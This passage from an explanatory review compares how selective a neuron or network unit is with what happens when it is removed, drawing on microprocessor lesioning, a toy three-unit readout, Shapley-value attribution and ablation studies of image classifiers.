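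Barack and colleagues trace part of the confusion to different meanings of "cause". Suppose an animal has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that processing in the amygdala causes the fearful behaviour and that the ear does not. They mean causal *production*, which includes only the events most integral to bringing about the effect. Under causal *dependence*, anything that influences the behaviour counts as a cause, including the ear. Randomly perturbing the ear or the amygdala, which Barack and colleagues call causal *demonstration*, would show that each influences the behaviour. A test of necessity therefore cannot by itself distinguish the amygdala from the ear. Testing for specificity helps, because damage to the ear impairs every behaviour that depends on hearing.

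Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, find similar confusion over the word "mechanism". Some researchers use it for detailed, small-scale causes, others for almost any causal system, and some for relations that are not causal. When journal reviewers demand "mechanistic insight", one may accept factors that are necessary and sufficient for an outcome, while another wants to know how the process unfolds. Ross and Bassett ask researchers to specify which meaning they intend. Silencing and activation experiments can satisfy the first reviewer without showing the second how the process unfolds.

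### A test on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on a system whose workings engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still boot each game. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one.

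The fully specified claim of necessity is true: this chip, otherwise intact, cannot boot Donkey Kong without that transistor. An engineer could use this claim to predict what will happen when the same transistor fails in another chip running the same game. But calling the transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be "grossly misleading", as Jonas and Kording put it. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a fourth game might well need one that only Donkey Kong needs among these three. The 1,565 others are not useless either, since the simulation only booted the games and never played them.

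If removing a part disrupts only one of the few behaviours tested, that therefore doesn't establish that the part is specialised for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. They add that isolating one function in this way is extremely difficult in a brain.

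Jonas and Kording also found selectivity misleading. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, yet none of the five examples they show was directly related to that brightness. They analysed tuning and removal separately. A stronger test would drive a tuned transistor and see whether the pixel changed in the direction its tuning predicts, as in the stimulation of area AL. They also concede that the chip is deterministic and that brains seem to have much more redundancy, so the proportion of transistors that were necessary should not carry over to neurons.

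### Parker and Newsome's criteria

Parker and Newsome require more of a set of neurons than reliable firing, an effect of direct interference and a deficit after removal. Their other four criteria for linking neurons to a percept are:

- The experimenter measures the neurons' responses and the subject's judgements in ways that allow direct comparison.
- The neurons signal relevant information while the subject is making the judgement.
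- When the stimulus stays the same, fluctuations in their firing predict the subject's judgement on individual trials.
- Their firing does not depend on the type of movement the subject uses to report the percept.

The seven criteria avoid much of the later dispute because they apply to sets of neurons, require only some deficit, and do not require that stimulating the neurons produce a percept when no stimulus is present. They are weaker on specificity, because the removal criterion does not require the deficit to be greater for one kind of percept than for others, so cells in the retina could pass it for almost any visual judgement.

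## A small model in which preference and effect separate

A toy system of three units is enough to separate what a unit prefers from what it does. The system receives stimulus A or stimulus B, equally often. Its readout, D, is a weighted sum of the three responses, and it answers A if D is above zero and B otherwise:

$$D = (1 \times U_1) + (0 \times U_2) + (-1 \times U_3)$$

| Unit | Response to A | Response to B | Readout weight | Selectivity index | Accuracy with unit at zero | Accuracy with unit at its mean |
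|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 50% | 50% |
| U2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| U3 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

With every unit intact, D is 10 − 5 = 5 for A and 1 − 5 = −4 for B, so accuracy is 100%.

U2 looks like the ideal A detector. Its selectivity index is 1, and an observer who recorded from it alone could identify every stimulus. But its weight is 0, so silencing it or driving it to 1,000 changes no answers. U3 responds equally to both stimuli, so no score based on its responses alone would pick it out. Yet setting it to zero raises D to 10 for A and 1 for B. Both values are above zero, so the system always answers A and accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. Adding 5 to U3's activity on an A trial lowers D to zero and switches the answer to B.

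### Why the replacement value matters

If the experimenter fixes U3 at its mean of 5 instead of at zero, nothing changes, because U3 was already at 5. A laboratory that used zero could therefore report that U3 is necessary while one that used the mean reports that it is useless, and each would be right about its own experiment. U3 provides a baseline that the threshold depends on, but no information about the stimulus. With U3 at zero, D still differs by 9 between the two stimuli, and a system with a threshold of 5 would make no mistakes.

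More generally, replacing unit i's response to stimulus s, written r_i(s), with a fixed value a changes the readout by

$$\Delta D(s) = w_i\,(a - r_i(s))$$

where w_i is the unit's readout weight. If a is the unit's mean, D moves by equal and opposite amounts for A and B, and the size of the movement is the weight times half the difference between the two responses. If a is zero, D also shifts by the weight times the mean response, in the same direction for both stimuli. That second shift is the whole effect of zeroing U3.

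The better value depends on the purpose. Fixing a unit at zero is closer to what a drug does when it silences a cell, while fixing it at its mean removes its signal without changing its average activity. The mean can be a level that the unit never reaches on its own, such as 5.5 for U1. Fixing U1 there leaves D at 0.5 for both stimuli, so the system always answers A, whereas fixing it at zero makes the system always answer B. Accuracy is 50% either way, but an experimenter who tested only A, the stimulus U1 prefers, would find no deficit with the mean and total failure with zero.

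### Readout weights, decoder weights and tuning

In a linear readout, adding a small amount δ to unit i changes D by w_i × δ, whatever the stimulus, so the effect per unit of added activity is the readout weight w_i. Tuning depends on the unit's incoming connections, while the readout weight belongs to an outgoing connection, so units can have almost the same tuning and quite different weights, as U1 and U2 do. In a network with further nonlinear layers after the unit, the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activity replaces the weight and can vary across stimuli.

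A researcher who can't see the readout weights might try to estimate them by training a linear decoder on recordings. But a decoder for the toy system could work perfectly from U2 alone, which the system's own readout ignores. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Their example has two measurement channels, such as electrodes or small volumes in a brain scan. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both, but its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because adding it cancels noise, much as an untuned neuron can cancel fluctuations it shares with a tuned one. The first channel has a correlation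 of 0.83 with the condition, the second 0.04, and the decoder's output 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter, and the strength of the signal in each channel an activation pattern. For a decoder with a single output ŝ, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with that output:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})$$

Here x is the list of channel readings, Σ_x is their covariance matrix and w is the filter. In the example, the filter (1, 2) becomes the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel distinguishes the conditions. Researchers still use this transformation. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and treats the size of each pattern value as the strength of "neural engagement".

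But the pattern is a form of tuning and has the same limits. Haufe and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases an interpretable method could help a surgeon decide where to cut without damaging a function. In the toy system, even when the filter is the true readout weights, the pattern values for U1, U2 and U3 are proportional to 9, 10 and 0. A surgeon who relied on them would take the most care to spare U2, which has no effect, and might remove U3, which would reduce the system's performance to chance.

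### Redundancy and the Shapley value

If U1 has an identical twin and the readout takes the larger of their responses before subtracting U3, setting either twin to zero leaves accuracy at 100% because the other provides the same signal. Each twin's leave-one-out score, the drop in performance when that unit alone is missing, is therefore 0. The system still needs at least one of them, since with both at zero, D is −5 for both stimuli and accuracy is 50%. Driving either twin from 1 to 10 on a B trial switches the answer to A, so each twin is sufficient in context without being necessary.

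The Shapley value does give the twins credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Let v(S) be performance when only the units in the set S are working, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. For a group N of n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

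The sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i, and |S| is the number of units in the set. An equivalent procedure is to remove every unit in the group, put them back in a random order, note how much performance rises when unit i returns, and average that rise over all possible orders. For the twins, with U2 and U3 left intact, the formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

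The other twin also gets one half, so the two values add up to the pair's full contribution of 1. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) explains that this is the only way of dividing the total that gives nothing to a unit that never changes performance, gives equal credit to interchangeable units, and, when performance is a sum of several measures, gives each unit the sum of its credits on those measures.

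A Shapley value can still be ambiguous on its own. If ablation means setting a unit to zero, the original pair, U1 and U3, also get one half each, but for the opposite reason, since neither unit helps without the other.

| Pair | Replacement value | First unit alone | Second unit alone | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 and its twin | zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
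| U1 and U3 | zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| U1 and U3 | mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, use an extra measure that distinguishes the first two cases. They take the joint contribution of a pair and subtract what each unit contributes while the other is disabled. For the twins this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. For U1 and U3, with zero as the replacement value, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which indicates synergy, meaning that the units achieve more together than separately. The Shapley value doesn't settle the choice of replacement value either. In the table's last row, U3's share drops from one half to nothing when the mean is used instead of zero.

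Selectivity scores can miss redundancy between neurons and information that neurons carry only jointly. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that two neurons with identical outputs receive the same high mutual information score, although one could stand in for the other. In another of their examples, the class is A if exactly one of two on-off neurons is on. The two neurons together determine the class, although neither carries any information about it alone.

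### Computing contributions in networks and brains

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that even simple neuronal systems require experiments with multiple lesions, not just the removal of one part at a time. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates each element's contribution, its Shapley value, from the effects of many combined lesions. They demonstrated it on a model of a neural system and on data from reversible inactivation. Geneticists have a similar problem. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* notes that deleting a single gene often has little visible effect, possibly because of duplicate genes, alternative pathways or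 overlapping functions.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations, which doubles with every unit added. Ghorbani and Zou worked with Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, so they had to estimate the values by sampling. They removed filters in random orders, stopped each run once the network barely worked, and concentrated on the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean, so a filter that only provides a baseline, like U3, should get little credit.

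Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Filters that reduce performance get negative values. In a second network, which classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on the faces of Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. The top 100 filters in Inception-v3 tended to be in its early layers, where the filters with the highest values responded to features such as colour and vertical stripes. This suggests that a filter can matter a great deal without preferring any class, though Ghorbani and Zou did not compare Shapley values with a selectivity index.

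Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a much smaller system, a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in many combinations. Removing neuron 0, whose output meant "take no action", had almost no effect, but neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Cutting the connection through which neuron 0 inhibits itself did more damage than any other single cut. Without that inhibition, an input from another neuron overexcited neuron 0 and the player froze. Cutting that input as well restored normal play. Physiologists call such recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, and first described it in cats.

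Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to find out how the parts interact, since lesioning single neurons showed no sign of neuron 0's role. But single lesions correctly show that almost nothing happens if neuron 0 fails in an otherwise intact network. A Shapley value averages over many damaged states, most of which never occur in the working system.

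In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each neuron in a 36-neuron network contributed at every moment to the fluctuating signal the network generated. One neuron's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the signal was large. Across the network, the correlation between a neuron's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative. The readout weights explained part of the mismatch, because a large weight can amplify a tiny fluctuation. Training adjusted only those weights, not the random connections between neurons, so the mismatch may be smaller in networks where every layer is trained on the task.

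Researchers can rarely choose which combinations of areas are damaged in a living brain. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method of Keinan and colleagues to stroke patients, treating 150 brain areas as players and the rest of the brain as one more. These 151 players have 2^151 possible combinations, and strokes produce only a minute fraction of them.

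### When preference should predict effect

Selectivity should predict the effect of removing a unit if the readout weights follow the tuning. Suppose each weight is proportional to the unit's response to A minus its response to B. Fixing a unit at its mean then changes D by an amount proportional to the square of that difference, so the best-tuned units have the largest effects and a unit like U2 could not exist.

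Learning doesn't guarantee this arrangement, because a readout that learns to minimize errors also uses its weights to cancel noise. According to Haufe and colleagues, filter and pattern are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. Strictly, the channels must also have equal variance.

Redundancy must also be low, but trained networks often have a lot of it. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Amjad and colleagues found redundancy in a larger example, the fourth hidden layer of a network that classifies small photographs. About 100 of the layer's most informative neurons were enough for full performance,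 but the researchers had to remove about 250 neurons to destroy it.

The experimenter must also measure something relevant to the unit's preference. Meyes and colleagues found that removing one unit mainly affected recognition of the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, while removing another unit, which several digits depended on, lowered it by 44.5 points. Only about a tenth of the images show a 1, so removing even a unit essential for recognizing that digit will have a modest effect on overall accuracy.

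Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on one class at a time and found filters that mattered a great deal for that class and little for the rest. Removing 20 such filters for "carousel" left accuracy on that class at 8%. These filters often preferred features related to their class. One critical filter for zebras preferred diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells preferred dumbbell shapes, although another preferred people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. These examples give some support for inferring a filter's effect from its preference, but they cover only two filters for each of four classes, and the researchers interpreted the preferences by eye.

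Comparing units from different layers can hide a relationship that holds within each layer. Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of small image classifiers by mutual information with the class and removed them in order by setting each to zero. When they ranked all the neurons in a digit-recognition network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in later layers were more informative but also more redundant, so each one mattered less. The within-layer result was clear in networks of ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and proportional to positive ones. It was weaker in networks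 with S-shaped response functions or batch normalisation, a common method for keeping activity in a steady range.

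## Removing selective units from image classifiers

The three-unit system proves that a unit's preference and its effect can differ. To find out how often this happens in trained networks, researchers have mostly studied image classifiers. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are now small or old. A 2025 study by Lado and Dobs also used an older network, VGG-16, which was designed in 2014. The results may not apply to vision transformers, a different type of network that many current image models use.

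### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The second, a convolutional network with 11 layers, sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. The third, a 50-layer convolutional network of a type called ResNet, sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

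For each unit, the researchers calculated the class selectivity index from the test images, then clamped the unit to zero (for a feature map, at every position) and measured the damage as the rise in test loss. Loss is a score for the network's errors that also goes up when the network assigns less probability to the right answer. They then compared the units' rankings by selectivity and by damage using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

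In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Depth could have distorted these figures. In all three networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing units from later ones, and in the two convolutional networks selectivity increased with depth. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers. In later layers, where one would expect to find cat neurons, a unit's selectivity did not predict how much damage its removal did.

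The results were slightly less consistent when mutual information replaced the selectivity index. Mutual information seemed to have some relationship to a unit's importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but it was generally a poor predictor too.

However, engineers who prune networks, shrinking them by deleting parts, had already found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights is a good predictor of how much removing the filter will impair the network. Morcos and colleagues compared this sum with class selectivity. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

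Morcos and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation. The networks with it were more robust to the removal of feature maps, and their feature maps were less class-selective but carried more information about the class. The researchers took this to suggest that highly selective units might harm performance. That claim goes well beyond the ablation results, which come from networks already trained with their selective units in place.

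### Accuracy on single classes

Overall performance can hide a severe loss in one class, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the effect of removing units separately for each class. They trained both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. To remove a unit, they set its weights and bias (a constant added to its input) to zero, so its output was always zero.

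One feature map in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded most strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded most strongly to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it lowered accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, presumably because all three often carry lettering.

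For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. However, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Accuracy on a few classes rose slightly when a unit was removed, but these classes had no meaningful connection with what the unit responded to most strongly.

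Zhou and colleagues then found that removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, which confirmed the earlier finding, but tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. They describe this second correlation as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put its size at about 0.22 and call it "significant but relatively weak". (The published value is negative because the drops are plotted as negative numbers.) Barrett and colleagues' description is fairer, because a rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

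To see how much a class depends on a few units together, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all the classes in Places, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference. Because the procedure selects units by how much their removal lowers accuracy, it can't show that those units prefer the class. It may also exaggerate the drop somewhat if, as seems likely, the researchers chose the units and measured the drop on the same images.

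### Chance and the choice of the worst class

Picking the worst of 365 classes will produce a bigger number than averaging them, even if the unit has no special connection with any class. The size of this effect depends on how many images there are per class, which for Places was 200. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of images, as often for better as for worse, and regardless of class. The change in one class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of

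$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{200}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The largest of 365 such drops would typically be about three standard deviations, or 4 points. For chance alone to give a typical worst drop of 10 points, removing one feature map out of 256 would have to change the outcome on nearly a quarter of all images. That seems unlikely, and drops of 23 or 50 points are far beyond it. Drops on ImageNet need more caution, because there were only 50 images per class and 1,000 classes to choose from. The same 4% would typically produce a worst drop of about 9 points.

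Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct control for this problem. They removed random directions from the layer's activity by rotating it to a new set of axes and setting one axis to zero. Each direction is a weighted mixture of all the units. They then took the worst-affected class for each direction, as they had for each unit, and found that the drops were larger for the units. Choosing the worst class inflates both sets of figures, so it cannot account for the difference. The comparison shows that individual units are more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of units.

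We can infer a unit's effect from its preference only if removing the unit also harms its preferred class. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class would be harmed most by the unit's removal. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet, each with different random starting weights, and tested it on units from two further copies. It was right for 38% of the units, and for 39% when it used the match between each unit and a list of visual concepts. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time.

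A unit's preferences therefore help considerably in predicting which class its removal will damage most, but the prediction still failed for about three units in five. Some of these failures would have been near misses. For the bed unit, predicting "bedroom" would have counted as a mistake because youth hostels lost more accuracy. However, the classifier making the predictions could also raise its score by learning that some classes are fragile whatever the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues do not report a simpler figure, the share of units for which the class with the highest selectivity index was also the most damaged.

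### How both results can be true

When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. The 23-point drop for youth hostels therefore adds only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop.

If removing unit P from a network with 365 classes lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by about 0.05 points. If removing unit Q lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Q then seems about 18 times as important as P by the overall drop, but P seems 20 times as important as Q by the largest class drop. If selective units tend to be like P and unselective ones like Q, removing a more selective unit will tend to do less overall damage but more damage to a single class, which is the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

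This explanation works less well for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With only ten classes, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which is easier to notice. The training method may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, but the AlexNet with the bed unit did not have it. When Zhou and colleagues added it to that network, the largest class drops became smaller. Dropout, which silences a random selection of units at each training step, had a stronger effect. Applying it to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the class drops there, although the drops in the layer before increased.

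Accuracy on cats is the right measure for testing the claim that cat neurons matter for recognising cats. Morcos and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which shows how much the network as a whole loses, so their negative result does not refute the claim. The results of Zhou and colleagues support it only modestly, because many selective units turned out not to matter much for any class.

### Zero or the mean

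Morcos and colleagues chose to fix units at zero partly because this was less disruptive than fixing them at their average activity. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they removed increasing numbers of feature maps by each method, and fixing each position in a map at its average over the training images did significantly more damage. In the three-unit system the result was the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that ReLU units often output zero, so the layers that follow commonly receive zero as input, whereas the mean may be a value that the unit rarely takes.

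Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this finding in general. In their ReLU networks trained with dropout, setting neurons to zero did less harm than fixing them at their means, with a large difference in the second hidden layer. This is unsurprising, because dropout repeatedly sets units to zero during training. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, fixing neurons at their means sometimes did less harm. They note that fixing a neuron at its mean is equivalent to deleting it and adding its average contribution to the biases of the next layer.

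Neither study shows how much the choice between zero and mean ablation affects the link between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it. Morcos and colleagues calculated their correlations only from ablation to zero, and selectivity might predict the effects of mean ablation better or worse.

### Removing units in groups

Removing one unit at a time is a weak test because units are redundant, so Amjad and colleagues removed more and more neurons in order of rank. Their networks had no shared filters and classified MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks with different random starting weights.

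Besides mutual information, they used a score called Kullback–Leibler selectivity:

$$\max_y\ D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid Y = y)\ \|\ P(T)\big)$$

Here T is the neuron's output, reduced to on or off, and Y is the class. D_KL measures how much the distribution of the neuron's responses to class y differs from its distribution over all images, and the score is the largest such difference across classes. Like the class selectivity index, the score is high for a neuron whose output distinguishes one class from the others.

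Within the layers of ReLU networks, this score behaved much like mutual information, and removing the highest-scoring neurons generally did more damage than removing neurons at random. There were exceptions, such as the second hidden layer of the clothing network, where removing the least selective neurons also did more damage than random removal.

Simpson's paradox can explain the results that Morcos and colleagues got by pooling units across layers, but they also looked within layers and found no positive relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance. Batch normalisation is a more likely explanation for the remaining disagreement with Amjad and colleagues, who found that it weakened the relationship within layers.

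Some of the positive results were also easy to get. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those neurons left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the rest had a negligible effect. Almost any selectivity score would predict this, because a neuron that never responds has neither selectivity nor influence. A harder test would compare only the neurons that respond.

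In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer, one pair of units was strongly redundant. The network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either unit, but failed on those same images after losing both. Removing two units together can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for removing them separately.

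In the same network, the units that mattered most were generally those whose incoming weights had changed most during training. The incoming weights of four of the 20 units had barely changed from their random starting values, and removing any one of these units made little difference. Weight change can be measured without knowing what a unit responds to most strongly.

Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a larger network trained on ImageNet, and then retrained what was left. After losing a quarter of the filters in one of its two most sensitive layers, the network regained almost all of its accuracy within one pass through the training images. Even with about 80% of the filters in such a layer gone, it came within 4 points of its original score. A trained network can therefore need filters that it could do without after retraining.

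How much a network depends on single units also varies with how it solves its task. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels, and the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy from the removals than the five that did worst. The small effect of removing a single unit may therefore be partly a sign that the network generalises well, whatever its units respond to.

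### Selectivity for features

Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for classes, which left open whether selectivity for simpler features would predict how much removing a unit harms performance. Ukita (2018) studied that question in *Causal Importance of Orientation Selectivity for Generalization in Image Recognition*. According to Amjad and colleagues' summary, removing filters tuned to edge orientation from shallow layers harmed classification more than removing untuned filters did, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

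*Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* provides similar evidence from a network trained to detect natural sounds using recordings without music. Some of its units nevertheless responded selectively to music, and removing them made the network worse at detecting natural sounds. The paper suggests that these units represent general features that many natural sounds share.

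If that is right, the damage to overall performance depends on how many classes use the feature. Edges at a given angle appear in almost every photograph, so losing a filter for them should hurt many classes. Beds appear in only a few kinds of scene, so losing the bed unit severely hurt performance on those scenes but barely changed the average. A class selectivity index would score the edge filter lower than the bed unit, even though losing the edge filter should do more overall damage.

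### Selective groups and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear decoder trained on the activity of a network's units. Probes tend to work best on selective units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks also rely on these units, using AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and a 101-layer ResNet, all trained on ImageNet.

For a given class, they calculated each unit's selectivity, which is its average activity for that class minus its average for other classes, and its magnitude, which is its average activity over all images. Within each layer, they divided the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe to recognise the class from each group. Separately, they set each group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of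 all 1,000 classes. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

The probes did best on groups at both extremes of selectivity. Units that responded less to the class than to everything else were informative because their low activity indicated the class. But only a small subset of the selective groups did much damage when removed. In all four networks, removing the group highest in both selectivity and magnitude did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered the rank of the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while no group lowered "junco", a small bird, by more than 60. In the ResNet and MobileNetV2, several other groups also mattered.

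The mismatch is good evidence that a successful probe does not identify the units a network relies on. Choosing groups of units by their preference can still find ones that matter for recognition in some cases. For example, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports predictable recognition deficits after lesions to groups of similarly tuned units.

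Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only weak effects because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes strongly active units with weakly active ones. This is plausible, but the method itself favors strongly active units. Setting a strongly active unit to zero moves it further from its usual level than doing the same to a weakly active one, so it would tend to do more damage even if both units carried the same signal. Setting the units in each group to their mean activations instead of zero would separate these explanations. The damage score also covers only images of the class in question, so it does not show whether removing the most active and selective group for bookcases would have harmed other classes just as much.

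## Whether a network needs selective units at all

Ablation removes units from a network that was trained with those units in place, so it does not show whether the network could have learned the task just as well if none of its units had become selective.

To test whether a network needs selective units, researchers have to train networks that have the usual number of units but differ in how selective those units are. Batch normalisation and dropout tend to lower selectivity, but they also change many other things. Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity directly in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020).

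### Training with a penalty on selectivity

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, a selectivity regulariser, to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

In the first term, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the average class selectivity index. The researchers averaged the index over the feature maps in each layer and then over the layers, so that deep layers, which have more maps, would not dominate the average.

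Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. The researchers exempted the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective because each one gives the score for a class. They trained 20 networks at each value of α.

An 18-layer ResNet trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, classified 51.57% of test images correctly. With the penalty at α = −1, it reached 53.60%. The other two networks, ResNet20 and a version of VGG16, were trained on CIFAR-10, and the penalty didn't improve their accuracy but lowered it only slightly.

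| Network | Usual mean index | Reduced mean index | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Accuracy did fall in ResNet18 once the mean index was below about 0.10. The network might need a little selectivity, but a very strong penalty also competes with the classification term, and that alone could have lowered accuracy.

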